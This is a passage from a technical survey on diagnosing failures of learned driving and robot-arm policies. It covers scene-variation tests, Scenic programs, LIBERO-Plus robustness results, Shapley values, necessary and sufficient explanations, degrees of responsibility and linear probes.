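| Extra scenes from the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes made performance consistent throughout the day for every type of cloud, which suggests that the original training data had gaps. But the new training sets differed from the original in many ways, so the improvement doesn't prove that missing shadows were the gap.

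The controller still failed at the intersection after the first round of retraining. For the last row of the table, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of training scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line, and it did worse elsewhere on the runway.

In another attempt, they continued training the network trained on random scenes, using 20% more images. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images were ordinary ones, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. A shortage of intersection images therefore can't be the whole explanation. A single image taken there may hold too little information about where the centre line is, in which case the system would need a memory of earlier frames or a map.

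### Generalising from one mistake

The plots for TaxiNet needed thousands of runs, but in *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) began with a single misread image. Scenic, which the TaxiNet researchers also used, is a programming language for describing scenes, in which the user can fix any property or leave it random. A program that fixes every property to match the failing scene reproduces it. If the engineer then makes one property random, the program generates scenes that differ from the failure only in that property.

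The image came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and showed one car from behind, at a slight angle. A detection network reported three cars, so its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) was 33.3% on this image, compared with 83.1% on ordinary test images. The researchers generated 150 images for each of nine variations.

| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
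| Background | 50.5% |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, but always close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle, freely | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, but close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, but always close | 58.6% |

If precision rises a lot when a feature is free to vary, the mistake depended on that feature's original value. Changing the model and colour brought precision almost back to normal, while changing the background helped least. The researchers compared pairs of rows and concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed. Some of these comparisons are weak. For example, dropping the requirement that the car be close raised precision from 52.4% to 58.9%, but with 150 images per row, part of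 that gap could be chance.

They then replaced a tenth of the network's 4,000 training images. With new images of close cars, precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while the share of real cars that the network found fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Images matching the narrower description, "close car at a shallow angle", raised precision to only 84.0%, and cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the image the network originally got wrong lowered it to 78.7%. So the broader description, "a car close to the camera", was more useful for choosing new training images than either the narrower one or the failing image.

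This experiment tested a detector on single images and did not involve steering a vehicle. In a later article, also called *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended the language to scenes in which road users move and react, so an engineer can vary a complete closed-loop run in the same way.

### Learning rules from many scenes

With many features to vary, an engineer may prefer to let a program look for the pattern. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, did this for the same kind of detector in four types of road scene:

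1. Use a Scenic program to generate 950 random scenes, and record the features of each, such as the weather, the hour, and the cars' models, colours and distances.
2. Run the detector on each image and label the result correct or incorrect, counting both missed and false detections.
3. Learn rules that separate the two groups. One method was a decision tree. The other, called anchors, looks for a few conditions that make a particular result very likely in scenes similar to a given example.
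4. Add the best rule to the Scenic program, generate 500 new scenes that satisfy it, and measure the failure rate again.

| Type of scene | Failure rate, all scenes | Failure rate, scenes matching the rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Car within 8.84 m, on one side of a map line, and of the model "Pranger" |
| One car partly hiding another | 27.7% | 44.9% | Nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, weather not "neutral" |
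| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour |
| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular car models and narrow ranges of colour |

The scenes in step 4 are new, so the rules don't just reflect chance patterns in the first sample. The program also draws features such as the hour and the car model independently, so a rule about one is unlikely to reflect only its association with another. That could happen if the scenes came from a falsifier that searched near earlier failures.

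A rule can still include irrelevant conditions. For the partly hidden car, the best rule for correct detections also required a time after 7:30 and weather other than "neutral". These conditions can't explain why the detector failed in some of those scenes and succeeded in others. The failures and successes differed mainly in the distance of the nearer car. The engineer can check each condition by dropping it from the program and generating new scenes.

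The rule for the car that cuts in is harder to use because it specifies three car models and narrow limits on two of the cars' colours, which gives little idea of why the detector fails. Each failure rule describes only a small group of scenes in which failure is likely, so the rules missed most failures in the held-out scenes, and some matched none.

Kim and colleagues also found patterns of active units inside the network that tended to accompany correct or incorrect detections. They used these patterns to divide the images into finer groups before learning the rules. This generally improved the rules for correct detections but often made the rules for failures worse, because no pattern covered more than 27.6% of the failures.

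### Robot policies under changed conditions

Researchers now apply the same method to VLAs, usually in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one type of condition at a time and measured how often ten policies still completed their tasks. These are the success rates, in percent, for five of them:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera position | Robot's starting pose | Wording of instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
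|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Newer policies do much better. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.78% overall on the 10,030 altered tasks in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, with no training on them. Its weakest results are 84.37% when the camera moves and 83.74% when the arm starts in a different pose, compared with 98.51% when the light changes. The changes aren't of equal size, so these results don't show that camera position affects these policies more than light does. Some of the altered cameras are twice as far from the scene as the original.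 *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports 80.03% on the same benchmark, gives a similar warning about comparing the categories.

The drops alone don't explain why a policy fails, so Fei and colleagues ran narrower tests. They blacked out the cameras to find out why several policies coped well with changes of light. Success fell almost to zero when both views were black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs when only the main camera was black. The wrist camera stays close to the objects, and its view changes less when the lighting does. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera also lost 27.1 points from changes of light, compared with 11.3 for the version with one.

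They also tested adding objects and moving the target object separately. Most policies tolerated extra objects, but success dropped sharply when the target was somewhere new. The researchers infer that the policies had memorised where objects stand. This is plausible, but a policy would fail in the same way if it recognised the object but had never learned to reach its new position.

After retraining on more than 20,000 new demonstrations in varied conditions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different pose. A lack of varied camera views probably caused most of the failures when the camera moved. The failures from a different starting pose must have another cause, or need far more data to fix.

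### Objects that draw the robot away from its instruction

The small effect of rewording the instruction could mean that the policies understand language well, or that they hardly use it. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

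They conclude that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely, which is too strong, because OpenVLA-OFT uses the instruction when the scene doesn't show what to do. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also removed the instructions. The model's success rate fell only from 98.4% to 98.2% on tasks where the scene reveals what to do, but from 97.9% to 10.0% on tasks that share a single scene and differ only in their goal.

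Fang and colleagues then gave three policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. To test whether the object from the original training task was drawing the robot away from the instructed task, they removed that object and repeated the instructions.

| Policy | Touched the right object: training object present | Touched the right object: training object removed | Completed the task: training object present | Completed the task: training object removed |
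|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Removing any object also makes a scene less cluttered, so a useful control would be to remove one that the policy was never trained to pick up. Other evidence supports the researchers' explanation, though. They mapped where $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped in 50 trials, and with a new instruction many grasps were still around the training object. On a real robot, 4 of its 5 failures with an unfamiliar cube were of this kind.

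Even with the training object removed, OpenVLA-OFT touched the correct object in fewer than a third of runs, so the training object is not the only cause of its failures.

Fang and colleagues also tried a repair aimed at this fault. At each step they compute the action $a_{\text{with}}$ that the policy chooses with the instruction and the action $a_{\text{without}}$ chosen from the images alone, then exaggerate the difference:

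$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}),$$

with $\omega$ greater than 1. For $\pi_{0.5}$, this raised the share of runs that touched the right object from 30.8% to 40.5% across all their new tasks. Using a separately trained policy for the images-only action raised it to 46.3%. The improvement suggests that the instruction was already pushing the policy in the right direction, but too weakly.

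### Average sensitivity and the cause of one failure

Most of these figures are averages over many runs, and an average doesn't show what caused a particular failure. Suppose the cart fails in 45 of 100 scenes with shadows, and in 35 of the same scenes without them. Removing the shadows may have prevented 10 of the 45 failures and caused no new ones. Or it may have prevented all 45 and caused 35 new ones in other scenes, for example because a shadow had been hiding a misleading crack. So the chance that removing the shadow would have prevented a given failure could be from 22% to 100%. If only 5 scenes fail without shadows, the range narrows to 89% to 100%.

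Rerunning a scene with one feature changed shows whether that change affects the outcome in that scene, and large benchmarks can be set up to allow this. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 changes at three strengths, and matched each altered run to an unaltered one with the same task and random seed. Across 93,800 runs, success rates fell from 79–97% to 39.7–62.7%. Because the runs are matched, it is possible to look up which ones failed because of a change and which succeeded because of it, but the reported ratios combine the two.

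Averaging over policies hides even more. When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, the policies kept 48.5% of their normal success on average. But OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% and did nearly as badly with the mildest version, while several others kept more than 60%. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% under the other changes to the instruction, so "sensitive to language" is too broad a diagnosis. Motion blur gave a similar spread across policies, from 2.3% to 68.6%.

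On a real robot it is difficult to repeat a run exactly. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, try to estimate the answer from the current camera image instead. If $r(c; s)$ is the probability of failure in scene $s$ with a set of visual problems $c$, such as fog and blur, the benefit of removing problem $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = r(c; s) - r(c^{\setminus k}; s),$$

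where $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same set without $k$. They train a network that represents the scene and each visual problem separately and predicts the risk of failure from both. To estimate $\Delta_k$, they set the part for problem $k$ to zero and predict the risk again.

On a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, the measured benefit was 0.96 for restoring the light, 0.56 for removing fog, 0.24 for removing blur and 0.04 for removing an extra object. The network's estimates were within 0.03 of these figures. A general vision-language model, asked to rate how responsible each problem was for the failure, gave the harmless extra object 0.35. The object was visible to the model, but the model had no information showing that this policy ignored it.

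Yet the measured benefits are themselves averages over episodes, as Sobolewski and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that the estimates are right for a particular scene. Indirect evidence suggests that the network's predictions do reflect something about the individual run. Among simulated runs without visual problems, where an average can't separate successes from failures, the predictions were no better than chance at the start but moderately accurate by the end. The method also covers only the types of problem in its training data.

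### Features that nobody listed

An engineer can change only the features that the simulator has settings for, and will usually test only the changes that seem worthwhile. In the scenes with a partly hidden car, Kim and colleagues found that the game had placed pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The researchers could neither remove the pedestrians nor record their positions, so no rule could include them. They suspect that this is why anchors did no better than decision trees on these scenes, although anchors gave the best failure rules for the other three types of scene.

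An unlisted feature can still show up in the results if it varies with a listed one. None of TaxiNet's six parameters described a shadow or an intersection, but the shadow's effect appeared in the plots for time and cloud, and the intersection's in the plot for distance. In both cases, a person had to look at the images to identify the feature. The results can't reveal the effect of a feature that is the same in every test, so tests run only on runways with fresh paint can't show what happens when the paint has worn away.

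The simulator also has to reproduce what matters about the real scene. If it draws shadows with harder edges than real ones, the engineer may find a failure that never happens outdoors, or miss one that does. Physical tests, such as those in which Sobolewski and colleagues dimmed real lights and added a real object, avoid this problem. But the engineer can't restart a real robot from exactly the same state, so has to compare failure rates over many attempts.

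Changing a single setting can have several effects. Moving the robot arm to a new starting pose changes both what the cameras see and the movements the task requires. Deleting a lorry also deletes its shadow and reveals whatever was behind it. Chen and colleagues label each change by where they make it, and note that a change to the environment can also alter the camera image. The rerun correctly measures the total effect, but the engineer needs further reruns to find out which part mattered, as with the separate tests of shadows and light colour for the cart.

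### Distinguishing the possible faults

An engineer can also add a suspected trigger to a run that succeeds. This helps to separate faults that look the same when the engineer only removes things. The cart's failure at 17:00 had three possible faults behind it, and each predicts a different result in the noon scene:

- If the network follows the sharpest edge, the cart should also follow a garden hose laid across its path.
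- If the network has simply never met a shadow, the cart should ignore the hose but go wrong when the engineer adds a shadow, even one with soft edges.
- If the steering formula overreacts, the cart should swing wider and wider when it merely starts 0.2 m from the line, with nothing added.

These tests don't need access to the network's internals, and they suit faults that depend on recognisable features of the scene: reliance on the wrong cue, an untested range of conditions, or a memorised position. They are less useful when different internal faults lead to the same behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT might reach for the familiar object because it failed to process the new instruction, or because it processed the instruction but the sight of the object had more influence, and the arm would move the same way in either case.

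## How is responsibility divided when several features act together?

When several features contribute to a failure, changing them one at a time can make each look harmless. Sobolewski and colleagues found such a case in simulation, where the robot policy OpenVLA ran in poor lighting with its camera out of position. Their model estimated that correcting the lighting alone would reduce the risk of failure by 0.04, and correcting the camera view alone by 0.19. It estimated that correcting both would reduce the risk by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85.

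Poor lighting or a moved camera was usually enough on its own to make the OpenVLA policy fail. It failed in 85% of runs with only poor lighting and in 96% with only a moved camera. When both problems are present, fixing just the lighting would therefore still leave the policy failing in almost every run.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is one feature's share of an effect that several features produce together. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in risk from correcting a set of problems $S$. Imagine correcting the problems one after another, noting how much each correction adds, and then averaging over every possible order. With $n$ problems in a set $N$, the value of problem $i$ is

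$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the problems in $S$ come before $i$. With lighting and camera view there are only two orders:

| Order of correction | Gain from lighting | Gain from camera view |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, then view | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| View, then lighting | 0.67 | 0.19 |
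| Average (Shapley value) | 0.355 | 0.505 |

The two values add up to the full 0.86, as Shapley values always do. They give somewhat more of the credit to the camera view, but they don't predict the result of any single repair. An engineer who sees 0.355 for lighting and corrects only the lighting will gain 0.04. The values differ from the single-repair gains because the Shapley calculation gives each problem half of the interaction, $0.86-0.04-0.19=0.63$, which is the gain from making both corrections beyond the sum of their separate gains.

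Opposite situations can even produce the same values. Suppose the delivery cart leaves its path only when a shadow falls on a worn stretch of line. Removing the shadow or repainting the line would prevent the failure, and each feature has a value of 0.5. Now suppose the shadow and the worn line would each cause the failure alone. The engineer has to fix both, but each value is still 0.5.

The values also depend on how the engineer lists the features. When the engineer has to fix everything, listing the two halves of the shadow separately gives three features with a value of 1/3 each. The shadow's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the scene and the cart have not changed.

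### Shapley values for whole runs

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ combinations to test, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. Kim and Park did this for OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks in *IMPACT-VLA* (2026). They divided a successful run of each task into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movement changed. Within each phase they treated four inputs separately: the main camera, the wrist camera, the robot's readings of its own position, and the instruction. To remove an input, they replaced it with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and ran the task again from the start. A run with five phases therefore has 20 features and about a million combinations. Kim and Park sampled 128 orders, which takes 2,688 runs.

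They compared the Shapley ranking with one from replacing each block on its own. When they replaced the top-ranked blocks, the two rankings led to similar losses of success, scoring 0.810 and 0.780. When they kept only the top-ranked blocks and replaced everything else, the Shapley ranking scored 0.104 and the other 0.017. Both scores are low because a few blocks are rarely enough to complete a task, but one-at-a-time testing was clearly worse at finding inputs that work together.

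Some inputs could partly substitute for each other. Among 1,046 such pairs, the later input added 0.025 to the success rate on average when the earlier one was intact, and 0.082 when it wasn't. All the original runs succeeded, so these results show what success depended on. A failed run might depend on different inputs.

The choice of replacement matters too. Kim and Park also tried grey images, blur and noise, and the rankings from different replacements had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) shows why with two vehicles that both turn right at a signposted junction. The first follows the direction on the sign and chooses at random if the direction is hidden. The second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. The direction gets all the credit for the first vehicle's turn but only half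 for the second's. Both vehicles behave identically when the whole sign is visible, so the credit differs only because of what they would do with part of it hidden.

The same calculation can divide responsibility among moments in a run. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a Pong policy whose score fell from 21 to 15 when the screen went black at 15 of about 1,860 steps. They reran the game with different sets of steps restored to normal and found that only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, were responsible for the drop. To save computation, they calculated a value for each half of the run, discarded any half with a value near zero, and divided what remained again, for 11 rounds in total.

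The shortcut could miss blackouts whose effects cancel, for instance if one loses a point and another in the same half gains one. The credit for an early blackout can also include the benefit of avoiding later blackouts, because once a rerun departs from the recorded game, all its later steps are normal.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

An engineer can look for the combinations of features that matter instead of giving each feature a share of the responsibility. Elimelech et al. and Yaacov et al. do this for simulated cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. Let $E$ be the set of all obstacles on the track, and let $C(S)=1$ if the original type of crash happens when only the obstacles in $S \subseteq E$ are present.

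- A sufficient explanation is a set $S$ with $C(S)=1$, where no smaller set within $S$ also reproduces the crash.
- A necessary explanation is a set $R$ with $C(E\setminus R)=0$, where removing any smaller set within $R$ would not prevent the crash.

In the earlier example of the car that hits obstacle 6, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are one sufficient explanation, and obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are another. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation. They can replace each other, much like the lighting and camera problems, so removing just one of them leaves a sufficient set intact, and removing both breaks both sets.

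An engineer cannot always work out every necessary explanation from the sufficient ones by choosing obstacles so that each sufficient set loses at least one. This method would work if adding an obstacle could never prevent a crash, but it can, because the car steers around what it sees. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. Removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Without obstacle 0, the remaining obstacles evidently lead the car onto a safer path.

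A sufficient explanation guarantees the crash only when the track has no obstacles other than those in the explanation. A developer who keeps those obstacles and varies the others has to rerun each new scene to check that the crash still happens.

### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the size of a necessary set to measure how responsible each member is. In their example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote could change the result. Each supporter therefore belongs to a necessary set of six and has a responsibility of 1/6.

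For obstacle $i$, the degree of responsibility is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|R_i|},$$

where $R_i$ is the smallest necessary explanation that contains $i$. If there is none, $r_i=0$. Obstacle 6 in the example has a responsibility of 1, since removing it alone prevents that crash, and obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/2 each.

Unlike Shapley values, this measure distinguishes the cart's two situations:

| Cause of the cart's failure | Shapley value of each feature | Responsibility of each feature |
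|---|---|---|
| Shadow and worn line together | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shadow or worn line alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

However, responsibilities don't add up to a fixed total, so they aren't shares of a whole. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6. The measure also treats every outcome as yes or no, so it can't distinguish reducing a risk by 0.04 from reducing it by 0.19.

Responsibility also depends on which changes the engineer considers possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. If each voter has to cast all their votes together, the smaller voter can never change the result and has no responsibility. If the larger voter could split their votes 4–4, the other three votes would decide the result, and the smaller voter's responsibility is 1/2.

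### Searching with fewer simulations

A scene with 15 obstacles has 32,768 possible subsets, so testing them all takes a lot of simulation. Yaacov and colleagues use estimated responsibilities to decide where to look for a necessary explanation:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles from the original scene and rerun each version. Consider only obstacles that the car observed before it crashed.
2. Keep the removals that prevented the original crash, and discard any that contain a smaller successful removal.
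3. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
4. Starting with the full scene, remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens.
5. Search the subsets of the removed obstacles for the smallest one that is enough.

The search always finds a valid explanation if one exists, since in the worst case step 4 removes every obstacle that the method is allowed to move. A poor estimate of responsibility only makes it slower. To find sufficient explanations, Elimelech and colleagues use nearly the same method but start with an empty track and add obstacles until the crash happens again. These are the median numbers of simulation runs for their 32 crashes:

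| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search, 100 random removals | Guided search, 200 random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

The guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, but it took more runs on the tracks with the fewest obstacles. With 15 obstacles, 100 random removals gave such a poor ranking that the method typically added nine or ten obstacles before the crash happened again, which left up to 1,024 subsets to check. Doubling the number of random removals saved more runs than it added.

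For necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues tested scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles on 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive. They didn't let the search remove the obstacle the car hit, because that solution is trivial. The guided search needed fewer runs than exhaustive search in all 75 comparisons, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 301 to 76. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

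### Comparison with DeCaF and random search

Once an engineer knows which obstacles matter, it may be enough to move them rather than remove them to prevent the crash. Yaacov and colleagues compared this approach with two methods that search directly for a similar scene without the crash. One makes random changes, and the other is DeCaF, which Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul developed for simulated control systems (*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, 2026).

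DeCaF generates passing and failing tests and trains a model to predict the result from the inputs. It uses the model to search for a passing input close to the failing one, then checks the candidate in the simulator. The best version searches among the passing tests it has already generated, and it repaired 82% of failures on average across three systems.

A repaired input can still contain irrelevant changes. In one example, a car's engine exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. DeCaF reduced the throttle at the start, but it also changed the brake after about 17 seconds and the throttle again after about 36. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, the later changes can't have helped. Ghazal and colleagues test for irrelevant changes by restoring each input's original values and rerunning the simulation.

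In the comparison, Yaacov and colleagues' targeted method used a third of its simulation runs to look for necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. On MetaDrive's straight tracks, with 100 runs per crash, this prevented the original crash in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 15% to 35% for DeCaF and 30% to 45% for random search. In LiteRacer, random search prevented every crash, so the targeted method could improve only by making smaller changes. With 400 runs, the targeted method's successful scenes were closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of 75 comparisons across the two simulators.

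The small budget may have disadvantaged DeCaF, because its model needs data. In their own experiments, Ghazal and colleagues generated the training tests for each requirement with 30 or 50 searches of up to 300 simulations each. DeCaF might do better against the targeted search if an engineer already had thousands of tests.

### How far an obstacle has to move

Removing an obstacle is a large change, and treating all removals alike can make the ranking too coarse. In the scene where obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form the sufficient explanation, removing any one of 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash. All five have a responsibility of 1, so the ranking doesn't help find the three that are sufficient.

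For continuous inputs such as positions, Yaacov and colleagues replace the number of changed features with the distance between the original scene and the nearest changed scene that avoids the crash:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{1+d_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance for the closest successful change that includes obstacle $i$. The estimated responsibilities were 0.90 for obstacle 8, 0.66 for obstacle 9, 0.55 for obstacle 7, 0.38 for obstacle 5 and 0.36 for obstacle 0. The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation now rank highest.

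This ranking reduced the number of runs needed to find an explanation. It was also better when a crash had several explanations. Yaacov and colleagues scored each ranking by how early it covered all the obstacles in each explanation, with higher scores being better. On one narrow track with 12 obstacles, the ranking scored 0.45 with distances and 0.10 without. Using distances raised the score in 74 of 75 settings and left it unchanged in the other.

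The engineer has to choose how to measure distance, and the choice affects which changes count as small. Moving an obstacle half a metre sideways may open a gap for the car, while moving it half a metre along the track may hardly matter. Yaacov and colleagues tried two distance measures and found similar advantages with both.

### Estimating the effect without a rerun

These searches need hundreds of repeatable runs, whereas Sobolewski and colleagues' model needs only the current image and instruction. A pretrained network turns these into a list of numbers, from which the model computes a code $z_s$ for the scene and a code $z_c$ for visual problems, with a block of four numbers for each known problem. Its estimate for problem $k$ is the fall in the predicted risk $\hat r$ when it sets that problem's block to zero:

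$$\hat\Delta_k=\max\{0,\ \hat r(z_c;z_s)-\hat r(z_c^{\setminus k};z_s)\}.$$

Setting two blocks to zero at once gives an estimate for correcting both problems. The researchers obtained the 0.86 for lighting and camera view this way.

A block of zeros means "problem absent" only if training makes it so. The training penalises the model for:

- predicting the wrong outcome for a run;
- failing to show in each block whether its problem is present;
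- having a block far from zero when its problem is absent;
- revealing in the scene code whether any problem is present, since the risk prediction could then bypass the blocks;
- predicting a risk, after setting a block to zero, that differs from the average risk in images without that problem.

Dropping the last penalty raised the average error for single problems from 0.092 to 0.132. The codes are still not fully separated. A network trained to detect the problems from the scene code alone scored 75, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

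For runs with several problems at once, Sobolewski and colleagues report the regret and the average error in the estimated benefits. Regret is the benefit lost by choosing the correction that a method ranks first instead of the best single one. They also prompted three vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to rate each problem's responsibility from 0 to 10.

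| Method | OpenVLA error | OpenVLA regret | $\pi_{0.5}$ error | $\pi_{0.5}$ regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scene and problem codes | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| One model without separate codes | 0.265 | 0.256 | 0.169 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.252 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0.310 | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.292 | 0.107 | 0.307 | 0.026 |

The model without separate codes was good at detecting which problems were present, but it could predict risk directly from the image features without using that information. Marking a problem as absent therefore had little effect on the predicted risk.

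The comparison with the vision-language models isn't entirely fair. They saw one success and one failure for each problem, plus a clean pair, while the trained model learned from about 1,500 runs of the same policy. The vision-language models also rated responsibility rather than estimating reduced risk, so some of the error comes from the difference in scale. Regret avoids that problem because it depends only on the ranking, and by that measure the gap was much smaller for $\pi_{0.5}$.

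Regret is also limited because it considers only one correction at a time. When the lighting is poor and the camera has moved, a method that recommends correcting the camera has no regret, even though this correction leaves most of the risk in place. The engineer needs the estimate for both corrections together to see this. The estimates can also differ between policies facing the same problems. OpenVLA had several strong interactions, while $\pi_{0.5}$ was mainly sensitive to blur, and the benefits of its separate corrections were nearly additive.

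### Vision-language models as judges of cause

The vision-language model that overrated the harmless extra object on the real robot arm was GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ratings of the other three problems were also above the measured benefits:

| Problem | Measured benefit of removing it | Trained model's estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
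| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the four problems correctly, but an engineer who relied on its value of 0.35 for the extra object would expect removing that object to help substantially. The measured value was 0.04, which is a difference of one failed run with 25 runs per condition.

A model that explains a failure from a recording also has to recognise that the robot failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and more reasoning didn't help. Cropping the image to the region that determined the outcome improved the best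 model by about 2 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but a camera view that hides the point of contact limits any model.

Additional sensors can supply some of the missing evidence. *ProTracer* (2026) describes a method that turns the robot's own position and movement signals into text and gives them to a vision-language model along with the images. The model then looks for when the run first went wrong.

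*Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) reports that researchers usually judge such explanations by their wording, either by comparing them with a reference text or by asking a language model to grade them. An explanation that names the extra object as the cause could score well if the reference text does too, even if the robot fails just as often without the object. Sobolewski and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they measured what happened without each problem.

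### Causes outside the list

All these methods divide responsibility among candidates that someone has chosen. Sobolewski and colleagues' model can flag an image as unlike its training data, which helps detect a new kind of problem, but it has no block to set to zero for that problem. The obstacle experiments fix the shape of the track, so a sharp bend can never appear in an explanation, even if the crash depends on it. Elimelech and colleagues treat the track as an unstated part of every explanation.

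Even with a complete list, there may be several correct explanations, as with the car that hits obstacle 6. An engineer who sees only one of them can choose the wrong repair, but finding several takes more simulation. The smallest explanation isn't always the most useful, since an engineer may find it easier to move two parked bicycles than one building.

Removing a feature may also be the wrong change to test. If a car hits a pedestrian, deleting the pedestrian from the scene prevents the collision but doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. The engineer should instead keep the pedestrian and change something that might affect detection, such as the lighting or the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

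## Can concepts inside the network show what the policy got wrong?

If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its network may have failed to detect the person, or it may have detected them and still not braked. An engineer who changes the pedestrian's coat and reruns the scene gets only indirect evidence about which happened. Concept methods look for direct evidence inside the network, such as activity linked to the concept "pedestrian ahead".

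Saliency maps, counterfactual images and semantic perturbations mostly identify what triggered a failure. Concepts give more direct evidence of the fault, because they can show what the network computed from the scene. They are most useful for end-to-end policies, which have no separate position estimate to check.

### Linear probes

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activation. A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a concept $c$ from an activation $h$:

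$$\hat c = w\cdot h + b.$$

To train the probe, the engineer records activations over many runs, takes the true value of the concept from the simulator, and fits $w$ and $b$. The engineer then tests the probe on new runs.

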